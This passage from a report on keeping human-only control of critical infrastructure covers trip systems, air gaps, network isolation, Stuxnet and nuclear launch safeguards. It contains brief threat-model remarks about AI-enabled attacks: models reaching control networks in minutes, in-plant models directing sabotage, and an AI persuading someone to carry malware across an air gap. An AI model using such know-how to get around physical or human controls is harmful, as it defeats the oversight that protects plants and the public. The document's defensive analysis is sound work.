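Even when a manual trip switch is wired straight to the breakers, the operator may still depend on software for the readings that show when to use it. To trip the reactor at the right moment, the operator needs a few trustworthy instruments whose signals don't pass through the computers. A fake order is as dangerous as a fake reading, as with the hand-operated valve described earlier.

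### Safety instrumented systems

Outside nuclear power, many plants put their trips in a safety instrumented system (SIS), a set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that shuts down a dangerous process. The SIS is separate from the system that runs the plant day to day. Its logic can be built from relays, but newer plants usually use a PLC built for safety.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers the design of electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industries. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both sort protective functions into safety integrity levels. For functions that act only occasionally, level 1 allows an average probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4. A function must also meet the standards' rules for design, software and maintenance.

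To estimate the probability, engineers start with λ, the rate at which faults appear that would stop the trip from working and that nobody would notice. Staff test the equipment every T hours and repair whatever they find. At time t after a test, the chance that one channel has such a fault is about λt. It starts at zero and rises to λT, so the average is

λT/2

If two channels are independent and either can cause the trip, both must have failed. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. But real channels also share causes of failure, such as dirty oil or the same mistake in maintenance. Engineers write β for the fraction of faults that affect both channels, and add a common-cause term:

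(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

In this hypothetical example, λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is one year (8,760 hours), β is 5%, and each channel causes one false trip every ten years.

| Arrangement | Independent faults | Common cause | Total | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | none | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | Every 10 years |
| Two channels, either can trip | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Every 5 years |
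| Three channels, any can trip | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | About every 3 years |
| Three channels, two must agree | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Rarely |

A single channel fails on about 1 demand in 230, and two channels both fail on about 1 in 4,100. Common causes account for about 90% of the risk with two channels, so adding a third of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Halving β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from common causes, would reduce the risk to about 1 in 7,000. An owner who can afford only one improvement should therefore make the two channels less alike rather than buy a third.

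These formulas assume that faults appear at random, regardless of when the plant needs protection. An attacker can disable the trip first and then create the dangerous condition, and an annual test doesn't help if the attack happens a week later. Two identical programmable channels are also likely to share the same weakness, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. Failure rates measured in normal operation can't provide a λ for such attacks.

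If an attacker has compromised the programmable channel but the second channel is a mechanical trip with the same fault rate λ as before, the protection fails on about 1 demand in 230. Two identical programmable channels would probably fail every time under the same attack. Even if the mechanical trip developed faults five times as often, the protection would fail on only about 1 demand in 46. These figures hold only if the attacker can't reach the mechanical trip and the two channels don't act through the same valve.

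### The turbine at Salem

On 9 November 1991, eight years after the breakers stuck in Salem's Unit 1, the turbine in Unit 2 broke apart. *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (Ornstein, 1995) describes the failure in detail.

Staff were running a monthly test at full power. To prevent the test from tripping the turbine, an operator held down a lever that disabled the mechanical overspeed trip and 12 other trip signals, leaving only three solenoid valves to protect the turbine. The oil pressure then dropped for a second and a half, which tripped the reactor, but the steam valves began to open again because all three solenoid valves had stuck. When the generator disconnected from the grid, the turbine lost its load and accelerated.

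The turbine, which normally ran at 1,800 revolutions per minute, reached about 2,900. Blades went through a steel casing more than an inch thick, and hydrogen from the generator exploded. The plant was down for six months, and repairs cost between $100 million and $600 million.

Two of the valves had failed a test three weeks earlier. Staff started the turbine anyway because they didn't believe both could have failed at once and assumed the procedure was wrong. The usual test also couldn't reveal a single failed valve, since the other valve in the pair would make the result look normal.

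The manufacturer had estimated the chance of a turbine throwing out fragments at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per year. Ornstein estimates from the accident that destructive overspeeds happen about once in 1,000 turbine-years. An estimate from one event is very rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The manufacturer had assumed better testing and maintenance than Salem carried out, and had left out common-cause failures involving people and equipment.

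Software did not cause any of these parts to stick. NRC's *Preliminary Case Study Report on Solenoid Valve Problems* found more than 25 events at US reactors in which common causes affected over 600 solenoid valves. An owner who replaces two identical computers with two identical valves still has the common-cause problem, although a remote attacker will find it harder to exploit.

The mechanical trip could have saved the Salem turbine if it had been on. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Case Study of an Integrated Hydrogen Generation Plant* (Eggers, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2021) lists a digital version of the same event as a possible result of a cyber incident, in which the digital control fails to trip on overspeed while the mechanical trip is disabled. Hope Creek, the plant next door, tested its mechanical and electrical trips separately and left one working while it tested the other. Salem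 later added a backup valve to protect the turbine during tests. Any plant that keeps a mechanical trip as its defence against software should also keep its turbine protected while testing that trip.

### Aurora and Triton

The 2007 Aurora generator test, which Assante led at INL, showed how a protective device could itself cause damage. All generators on a grid turn in step, and if a breaker reconnects one that has drifted out of step, the grid jerks it back, violently straining the shaft. EPRI describes how the breaker repeatedly disconnected the test generator and reconnected it out of step until the strain damaged it. The machine was a diesel generator rated at 3.8 megavolt-amperes, or about 3 megawatts.

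Accounts differ on whether the normal protections were working. One of these, the synchronism check, is a relay or function meant to stop the breaker from closing at the wrong moment. Power Magazine reports that the planners left such relays on to reflect real conditions. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) says the breaker operated without the check because the test assumed attackers had defeated it.

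If Power Magazine is right, a standard protection wasn't enough. By GE's account, the test shows only what can happen after an attacker has removed such a protection, which is less surprising. Either way, the breaker needed a limit that the attacker couldn't change or avoid. Roxey's box for large pumps uses the same idea.

Triton was a 2017 attack on a working plant. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* places it at a petrochemical site in the Middle East that August. The attackers gained remote access and used malware written for the site's programmable Triconex safety controllers. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)* calls it the first attack to target a safety instrumented system (SIS).

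The plant shut down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. McAfee says the attackers' goal was unclear. Mandiant, a security company quoted in The Washington Times (2017), had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down inadvertently.

The Triton attack showed that separating a safety system from the ordinary controls doesn't protect it if both are programmable and an intruder can reach both. *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems* explains that the attackers went through a workstation connected to the safety equipment. Engineers need such a workstation to change the program, but a spring or relay circuit doesn't have one. The controllers had a physical key switch to restrict programming, but according to public accounts, staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

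The attack caused no known physical damage, and it isn't clear that it would have. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports, citing the security company FireEye, that the same group had also entered another facility, where it spent almost a year in the network before reaching the safety system's workstation. That took a lot of patient human work, and AI can now do much of this kind of work faster.

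### US nuclear rules on diversity

US nuclear regulators worried about common-cause failure long before Triton. Criterion 22 of the NRC's general design criteria, which Rosa quoted to Westinghouse, requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" to avoid losing a protective function. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, as the two coils in a trip breaker do. Criterion 23 requires protection systems to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state.

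The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* cites estimates that if the reactor protection system never worked, core damage would be 1,300 times as frequent at the Surry plant and 450 times as frequent at Sequoyah.

A separate rule covers what happens if the rods don't fall when they should. According to NRC's *Issue 115*, Westinghouse plants must have another system, independent of the reactor trip system, that trips the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps. The pumps send water to the steam generators so they can keep removing heat from the reactor. This system limits the harm from a failed trip, but it doesn't drop the rods.

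With digital protection, one software error could disable every channel. Since 1993 the NRC has asked owners to analyse that case and provide a different means of protection where the result would be unacceptable. It has also called for manual controls for the most important safety functions, located in the main control room and independent of the computer system. In 2023 the Commission revised the policy to give owners more freedom to justify other arrangements with risk estimates, a change that matters more as plants replace analog protection with digital systems.

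Redundant systems can be diverse even if they are all digital. Eggers and colleagues describe diversity as using different technology in redundant parts, and their examples are different vendors, platforms and operating systems. The rules were written mainly to deal with shared bugs, which two such computers are unlikely to have, but a capable attacker could study both. AI probably makes this kind of diversity less valuable because it makes a second system easier to learn, but it doesn't help software get past a spring or a padlock. A plant that relies on diversity against AI-enabled attacks should have at least one non-digital channel for its worst events.

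### False trips and keeping a plant running

Adding channels that can each trip the plant makes dangerous failures rarer but false trips more common, as the table of failure probabilities shows, because any channel can trip the plant by mistake. Requiring two of three channels to agree is usually a good compromise. With the assumed figures, it raises the chance of a failed trip from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ but removes most false trips.

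Scharlach and Young, who work for a company that makes protective relays, point out that after a false generator trip, staff can spend a long time looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and the grid loses the generator's output. If trips happen too often, people will also be tempted to bypass the device. But a delayed trip can leave a damaged generator running and make the damage worse.

Fail-safe design also makes it easier to shut a plant down on purpose. Westinghouse told the NRC that nearly any failure in its automatic trip system would trip the reactor. This is the right choice for safety, but an attacker doesn't have to defeat the protection to cause a blackout. Software that controls the ordinary equipment may be able to disturb the plant until a working trip system shuts it down. The crew can't simply override such a trip, and shouldn't be able to. For example, the high-pressure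 trip on a Westinghouse reactor is always in service and has no bypass.

Just after a trip, a reactor's fuel still produces about 6% of its full-power heat, and it needs cooling for a long time afterwards. If the pumps and valves that provide the cooling depend on compromised software, a reliable stop switch doesn't ensure that the crew can keep the fuel cool.

Trips and padlocks therefore give people a strong means of stopping a station, and sometimes of preventing a restart, but not full control of it. To keep the station supplying electricity, the crew would also need a way to regulate the turbine, fuel and cooling without the compromised software, which trips and locks do not provide.

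## Air gaps, one-way links and cutting a site off from other networks

A crew may not have to run a station without its computers if it can cut off whoever is attacking them. The crew can go on using the turbine controller as long as nobody outside can reach it and nobody has already tampered with its program. Disconnecting the station usually costs far less than fitting and staffing mechanical governors. But it works only if every outside connection is gone, and owners often wrongly believe they have removed them all.

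### What each kind of separation blocks

The most detailed public advice on the subject is *CI Fortify* (2026), which Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote with US and other partners. It distinguishes isolation, the ability to disconnect and keep operating, from physical separation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers.

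A plant can be physically separate without being isolated, and the reverse. Suppose it has its own switches and cables, plus one cable to head office. It is mostly physically separate, but an attacker at head office can reach it until someone unplugs that cable. If staff then can't log in because the server that checks their passwords is at head office, the plant is disconnected but not isolated.

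Many companies use virtual networks instead of physically separate ones. A single switch carries several networks, marks each message with a number, and forwards it only to sockets assigned the same number. Only the switch's settings keep the networks apart, so anyone who can change those settings can connect the networks. The Australian Signals Directorate rates controls of this kind "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a stopgap.

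A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other, and no fibre going back. If the diode points out of the plant, engineers at head office can see how fast a turbine is spinning but can't send it a command. Most network software waits for a reply confirming that each batch of data has arrived, so the plant needs a computer on its side of the diode to supply those replies, and staff there can't tell whether the data got through. A badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping these exchanges.

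| Arrangement | What it blocks | What still gets through | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual network | Ordinary traffic between the networks | Traffic from an intruder who controls the switch | A change of settings |
| Physical separation, with one link left | Attacks through shared equipment | Whatever the link allows | Misuse of the link |
| Data diode pointing outwards | Every message into the plant by that route | Data leaving the plant, and anything arriving by another route | Someone rewiring it or adding a link |
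| Isolation by unplugging cables | Network traffic from outside | Malware already inside, portable drives, laptops, unknown radios | Someone plugging a cable back in |
| Air gap | Network traffic from outside | The same things as with isolation | Someone adding a connection |

A diode pointing inwards, perhaps to deliver software updates, would carry malware just as well as updates.

An isolation point can be a human-only control point. If a worker unplugs a cable and locks the cabinet, no command can reconnect it, but software can reverse a firewall block that an operator turned on by clicking a button. The two can look the same in a written plan, so someone has to check which one the site has.

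### From three months in Australia to "weeks to months" in the US

CI Fortify began in October 2025, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asked operators of critical infrastructure to develop the ability to isolate their vital systems for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. Heidi Hutchison, an official at the directorate, explains in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that a company can do without its billing system for a week or two, but a period of three months makes it work out what it really needs.

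The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its own version on 5 May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA told operators to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet and vendors would be unreliable and that attackers would already have some access to their OT. CISA told them to plan to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". It also began pilot assessments of whether operators could do this, although the regional offices that support the work had lost many staff.

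CISA had spent years trying to remove Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, from US infrastructure. Researchers kept reporting that the group was still there, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, denied that the plan for offline operation was a response to any one country and named the growing speed of AI as a main reason for it.

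CISA's initiative isn't binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that it may raise what regulators, insurers and courts expect of operators after an incident. The joint guide followed on 28 July, and the Australian directorate has no power to enforce it.

### Isolating a transmission company

The guide illustrates its isolation plan with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The customers and figures below are assumptions for illustration.

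The company starts by listing its vital systems, the smallest set that can deliver its critical service. These include the energy management system in its control centre and the control and safety systems in its substations. Payroll isn't on the list, but other systems are harder to classify, because the OT may depend on something running on an office server that nobody thinks of as vital.

Next, the company identifies its critical customers and sets a target for serving them. It might promise a hospital, a waterworks and a naval base 150 of the 900 megawatts it normally carries. This decides who gets power, so it is a matter of custody as well as security. The plan works only if these customers have their own breakers.

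The company then groups its equipment by importance and exposure, and maps every connection to the vital systems. The map should cover office networks, vendors' remote access, cloud services, neighbouring utilities and the system operator that balances the wider grid. For each connection, the company records who owns it, what it carries and how long the company could do without it.

The next step, building the isolation points, is probably the most expensive. The company has to give its OT separate switches and servers, and separate copies of any service the OT now shares with the office, such as password checking, backups and clock signals. The office network must also have no control over the backup generators.

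With all this in place, the company can write a plan for cutting itself off in stages:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT.
2. Stop staff on the company's premises from reaching it remotely.
3. Cut every connection between the OT and the company's other systems.
4. Cut the less important connections to other companies' OT.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The early stages close off the routes an attacker is most likely to use and hardly affect the electricity supply. By the last stage, the company has also lost its data link to the system operator, and the two have to coordinate by telephone or radio.

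The directorate advises companies to decide in advance what will trigger each stage. That matters more now that AI models can reach a control network within minutes, as they did in Booz Allen's lab test. A company that waits for proof of an intrusion before it starts stage 1 will probably act too late, so its triggers should include warnings from the government and from other companies.

The company should test the plan on all its vital systems together. If it tests one substation at a time, each might pass only because it takes its clock signal from another that is still connected. Staff also need a paper copy of the plan, since the digital copy may be on a server they have just cut off.

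After isolating a site, the company has to keep checking that the site is still cut off. Staff look for any path to the outside in the routing tables, the lists network equipment uses to decide where to send data. They also send test messages in both directions and raise an alarm if one arrives. These checks find a cable that someone has plugged back in by mistake, but they may miss a cellular radio inside a piece of equipment, because its traffic may never pass through the company's network.

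Isolation doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, as Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. His company sells controls for use inside the network, but he is right. Unplugging the cables stops an intruder from sending new commands, but malware with a timer will still run. This is why the directorate paired isolation with rebuilding. The operator needs tested copies of its software and settings, stored offline, and spare equipment to load them onto.

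### Grids that depend on other people's cables

Stage 5 is difficult to carry out. A transmission company's vital systems are spread over hundreds of kilometres, and its control centre has to communicate with the substations even when it is cut off from everything else. According to the guide, complete physical isolation may not be feasible for organisations like this.

A company that owns its communication lines can reserve separate fibres for the vital systems. If it rents capacity from a telephone carrier instead, it shares equipment with the carrier's other customers, so the directorate tells it to treat the carrier as potentially hostile and to encrypt everything with dedicated devices at each end. Encryption stops someone in the carrier's network from reading or forging a command, but not from cutting the line.

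Many grid operators do not encrypt their communications. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025) explains that the mandatory US security standards cover equipment inside a facility's perimeter but exclude most communications beyond it. Regulators made the exemption in the early 2000s because utilities leased their lines from telephone companies outside the energy regulator's authority. Several common control protocols neither encrypt commands nor check who sent them. In 2016, malware used protocols of this kind to open breakers and black out parts of Kyiv.

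Two incidents suggest what losing the links would mean. In 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off the remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating, but staff needed almost two months to reconnect them all because each one required manual work. In July 2026, an outage at the Australian carrier Telstra interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains. It would also have caused trouble for a utility that planned to coordinate by telephone while isolated.

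Generators on the same grid do share one signal that needs no network, which is the frequency of the alternating current. If demand exceeds supply, the machines slow down slightly and the frequency falls everywhere. Each generator's governor responds by raising its output:

ΔP/P = −(Δf/f)/R

where P is the generator's rated power, f the normal frequency and R a setting called droop, often about 5%. If the frequency falls from 50 to 49.9 hertz, a drop of 0.2%, a 100-megawatt generator with 5% droop adds 4 megawatts. Isolated stations can therefore share a shortfall without exchanging any messages, provided they have power to spare. But the frequency stays a little low, and the governors take no account of which lines are overloaded. People still have to sort that out between them.

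### The price of being cut off

The Australian Signals Directorate lists several risks of isolating a network. Software does not get security patches, outside specialists can no longer watch the network for intruders, and staff have to carry data in and out on portable drives. The machines that scan those drives for malware may also be out of date.

Missed patches matter less while nobody outside can reach the software, but when the company ends the isolation, the systems it reconnects may have three months of publicly known weaknesses. An attacker using AI could find and exploit these quickly, so staff should patch everything before reconnecting. An outward-pointing diode would restore some of the lost visibility by letting outside specialists watch the traffic without being able to interfere with the systems.

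Automated exchanges with other companies also stop. People have to do that work by hand, and the company may not have enough trained staff to keep it up for months. In a widespread crisis, every operator would want the same fuel, chemicals and repair engineers at once. Hutchison calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience", and these difficulties would give an operator reason to put it off.

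### How gaps fail

A lot of industrial equipment has no air gap. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 134,000 industrial control hosts exposed to the internet, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (December 2026). *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the security company Forescout found that OT often shared its part of the network with ordinary office equipment. Forescout and Censys both sell products that address these problems, but six US federal agencies confirmed in April 2026 that Iranian attackers had exploited internet-facing OT devices in water, energy and government facilities, disrupting operations and causing financial losses.

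Vendors' remote connections are another way into a site. Idaho National Laboratory reports that suppliers of grid equipment frequently insist on permanent remote access as a condition of the warranty. Under some contracts, a utility can't cut the connection even during a cyberattack without breaking the agreement. Other utilities discovered only after their systems were running that the supplier was collecting operating data. In 2024, some Deye inverters in the US, which convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into the grid's alternating current, shut down after the manufacturer remotely updated their software. There is no sign of an attack. The update apparently checked each inverter's location and disabled those in places where Deye hadn't authorised their use.

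A buyer can refuse such a contract, or at least negotiate. Shared services are harder to notice. If the office and the plant use the same system to check passwords, anyone who takes over that system in the office can log in to the plant as a legitimate engineer. Volt Typhoon copied databases of usernames and scrambled passwords from several US utilities and then moved towards the systems that manage substations. A shared clock signal is a milder problem, because it mostly causes trouble when someone cuts it off. The plant's clocks then drift apart, and engineers can't reconstruct the order of events after a fault.

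Undocumented radios would be worse than any of these, because the owner wouldn't know there was anything to disconnect. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. TechCentral's version of the story adds that, over the previous nine months, they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025) explains that an attacker could use such a device to get around the utility's firewall.

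The evidence is thin. Reuters relied on two people it didn't name and couldn't establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so nobody can work out how common the devices are. A manufacturer might also leave a radio in for innocent reasons, such as using one circuit board for several models. But an owner can't rule the problem out by reading the manual. Taking apart a sample of each delivery and checking for radio signals would help. A lockable disconnect between the inverter and the grid is a more certain protection, since it cuts off the inverter's power whether or not anyone has found the radio, though it also means losing the electricity.

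### Stuxnet

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the programs in the plant's Siemens PLCs and hid the changes from anyone who inspected them.

Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reconstructs how the attack probably happened, in an account it labels speculation. The attackers first needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or earlier malware may have stolen. They then needed a copy of the industrial equipment to test their code on. Someone with access to the site, possibly an unwitting contractor, may have brought the malware in on a portable drive. From there it spread in search of the laptops and other computers that engineers used to program the PLCs. Those computers usually had no network connection, so the malware probably reached them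 on portable drives too.

The earliest sample of the main version dates from June 2009, and a security company first reported it in June 2010. Symantec later found an older version designed to close valves at Natanz. Its creators were working on that version by November 2005 and had released it by November 2007.

Many people concluded from the Stuxnet attack that air gaps don't work. Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, analysed the attack in *To kill a centrifuge* and cites the emphasis on air gaps as an example of how badly people had misunderstood it. He is right that an air gap isn't enough to protect a target that a determined government wants to damage, since Natanz had one and still lost centrifuges.

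But crossing the air gap took the attackers a lot of work. Falliere and colleagues estimate that it may have taken five to ten core developers six months, besides testers and managers. The attackers then had to wait for the finished malware to get inside. The researchers dated ten initial infections at five organisations in Iran. These came an average of 19 days after the attackers completed the version of the malware involved, though the fastest took only 12 hours. Booz Allen's models took minutes, but they had a network path to follow.

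The attackers also couldn't control the malware remotely. The target computers probably had no internet access, so the programmers had to build every decision about the sabotage into the malware beforehand. If the plant had changed its equipment in the meantime, they might not have known.

Crossing the gap also made the attack easier to detect. Malware that must reach an unconnected computer on its own has to copy itself widely, and by September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 machines, some 40% of them outside Iran. This hindered the attackers less than the other two difficulties did, because nobody reported the main version for at least a year, and the researchers think the attackers had probably finished by then.

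AI will make parts of such an attack easier. It can do much of the programming, and a model running on a computer inside the plant could make decisions that Stuxnet's developers had to make in advance. An ordinary plant computer could run a small model, but not the strongest ones. Attackers would still have to get something physically across the air gap.

An air gap is most useful against the kind of mass attack that spread in late 2026. CISA said in November that the new AI attack tools had changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. In one campaign that Microsoft described, attackers tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. A controller with no outside connection receives none of those attempts. To reach it, an attacker has to single out the plant, learn about its equipment and find a way in through a person. Doing that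 to thousands of plants at once takes more work than scanning the internet.

The person with the drive is then the weak point. People disagree about whether a superintelligent AI could talk someone into carrying it. An ordinary contractor with an infected laptop is a more immediate problem. A plant can reduce that risk by keeping its own laptops on site, locking unused ports and never letting anyone connect a device alone.

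## Requiring people on the spot: keys, two-person rules and weapon locks

A plant that never lets anyone connect a device alone uses a two-person rule. Armed forces rely on such rules most heavily for nuclear weapons, where one person's mistake or betrayal could kill millions. The US has published a lot about its arrangements, including cases where people weakened them for convenience.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

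The Minuteman is a nuclear missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. Two-person crews control the missiles from buried launch centres. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes the sequence for the Minuteman II, an older model:

1. An alarm sounds, and the crew hears a coded launch order over loudspeakers.
2. The crew members check that the order is genuine and unlock a steel safe that holds two launch keys.
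3. They put the keys into two consoles. The commander reads out the codes that verify the order, and the deputy repeats them.
4. They turn the keys at the same moment. The consoles are 12 feet apart, so neither person can turn both keys.
5. Another launch centre or a command aircraft has to agree before the missiles leave.

All this took less than five minutes. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) notes that the Titan II, another missile of the period, also had launch switches too far apart for one person to operate alone.

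Crews check an order against a sealed authenticator, a code printed on a card inside an opaque packet. They break the seal and compare the card with the code in the order. Nobody at the launch centre has read the card before, and an intruder in the centre's computers won't find a copy there. But a match proves only that the sender has the code. Someone who stole it from the office that produces the cards could forge an order that passes the check.

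The current model, the Minuteman III, has a similar rule. In *The myth of the big red button*, an undated Air Force article, Wiese explains that each crew's key turn counts as one "vote", and a launch needs votes from two crews. The crews also need a launch code from outside, which four conspiring officers would still lack.

The keys don't guarantee that a person on the spot controls the launch. Turning them sends an electronic signal, and in one setting the missiles will also accept a launch command by radio from an aircraft, in case all the crews have been compromised. A program that could produce the right signals wouldn't need anyone to turn a key. The Air Force mainly defends against this with an air gap. One officer told Wiese that the missile complex is "off the grid" in most situations, and another called the age of its equipment "protection through antiquity", which modernisation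 could remove.

### "Always" and "never"

Under the "always/never" rule, nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never detonate otherwise. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its arming signals must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in a million in a credible accident.

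According to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command measures the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

To meet the "never" requirement, designers put the parts that trigger the explosion inside a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. Power can get through only at strong links, switches that pass current after receiving one particular pattern of long and short pulses. Any other pattern makes them lock up. Each weapon has two independent strong links:

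- The first responds to human intent. A person must enter its pattern, and the weapon cannot store it.
- The other responds to flight. Sensors supply its pattern when they detect the motion expected of a weapon on its way to a target.

Weak links are parts that the weapon cannot work without and that fail early in an accident. In a fire, a weak link fails before the barrier or the strong links do, so the weapon no longer works by the time stray current could reach the detonators.

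Engineers are confident that a single strong link will hold in all but 1 in 1,000 accidents. Two independent links would both fail in only 1 in a million accidents (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000), which is the required limit. But if 1% of failures affected both links, the risk would rise to about 11 in a million. The two links have different patterns to reduce this risk.

The intent link is a good model for other equipment, because the weapon doesn't hold the information needed to start it. But it protects against accidents better than against people, because its pattern only has to differ from anything lightning or a damaged circuit might produce, and an intruder who knew the pattern could send it.

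People can also remove the protection. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former weapons engineer, describes how the Air Force put a new bomb on ageing F-4 fighters in Europe. The aircraft couldn't send the intent pattern in flight, so the loading crew had to either enter it on the ground or set a switch on the bomb that bypassed the strong link. The Air Force chose the bypass, and the aircraft stood on alert carrying bombs with one of their two main safety features out of use. Stevens objected that the crew should at least enter the pattern as late as possible.

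Stevens tells a similar story about a B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 with two bombs aboard. All but one of the safety mechanisms in one bomb failed. Sandia, the laboratory where he worked, had already designed a modification to make the bombs safer in such an accident, but the kits were still on their way to the Air Force. He knew of no procedure for checking that such kits reached the weapons promptly.

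### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. It came out of a visit that members of Congress made to NATO bases in December 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory. At one airfield they found an allied aircraft ready to take off with US nuclear bombs and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

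Agnew had recently seen a coded switch at Sandia that engineers had designed for safety, and he realised that it could also keep a weapon locked until someone supplied a code. The device was first called a "Prescribed Action Link", but Stevens reports that the military services insisted on changing "Prescribed" to "Permissive". In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

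The PAL gave the US real custody of bombs on other countries' aircraft. The US could leave a weapon at an ally's base and still decide whether anyone used it. The crude alternative was that troops were supposed to destroy the weapons with explosive charges if an enemy was about to overrun the base. Stevens watched them practise and was later astonished by how much damage destroying the weapons en masse would have done. Some modern weapons have a command disablement system, which lets a person make the warhead unusable without an explosion.

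A PAL doesn't have to involve a person, though, because anything that has the code and can reach the lock can open it. Crews had to unlock the earliest type on the ground with a portable device, but a later type let them do it from the cockpit. Whether a PAL keeps software out therefore depends on where the codes are stored and how they are entered.

In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), the modest aim of all such measures is to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is valuable when armed guards are on their way, but much less so at an unstaffed substation.

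The military was slow to accept the locks. When two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region still had no locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, later said that the Air Force had set the unlock code for its missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

### One person at the top

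The two-person rule does not apply to the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to a 1948 policy, which a Defense Department report reaffirmed in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the president identifies himself with codes on a card he carries, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule his order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation more often than refusal.

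The crews' keys, safes and codes protect against a forged order but not against a real order based on false information. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond.

The main check on the information is a rule that warnings of an attack should come from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this "dual phenomenology". Each sensor's readings can be checked against the other's, just as an order can be confirmed by telephone. This check is weak if one program combines the radar and satellite data before anyone sees them, because an attacker who controls that program can make both agree.

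Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision on using nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out an order requires "positive human actions". This is a statement of policy and doesn't require any particular switch to be beyond software's control. The commander of Strategic Command at the time said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a person in the loop.

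A Senate committee went further in June 2026. Its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft doesn't include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president with ten minutes to choose from a list of targets that software wrote would still make the decision, but the software would strongly influence it.

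### Conventional and uncrewed weapons

Most conventional weapons have nothing like a permissive action link (PAL). When a crew member fires a missile from an armed drone, they press a trigger in a ground station, a radio link carries the command, and a computer on the drone releases the missile. The human approval is a message relayed by software. Some ship-defence guns have an automatic mode in which they find and shoot at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot.

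The automatic mode is justified because a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, which is too little time for two people to turn keys before the gun fires. The crew can still decide whether to switch the gun on. For drones, the last human-only control points are usually on the ground, where people take ammunition out of a locked store, load it and pull out the safety pins, which nobody can put back after takeoff.

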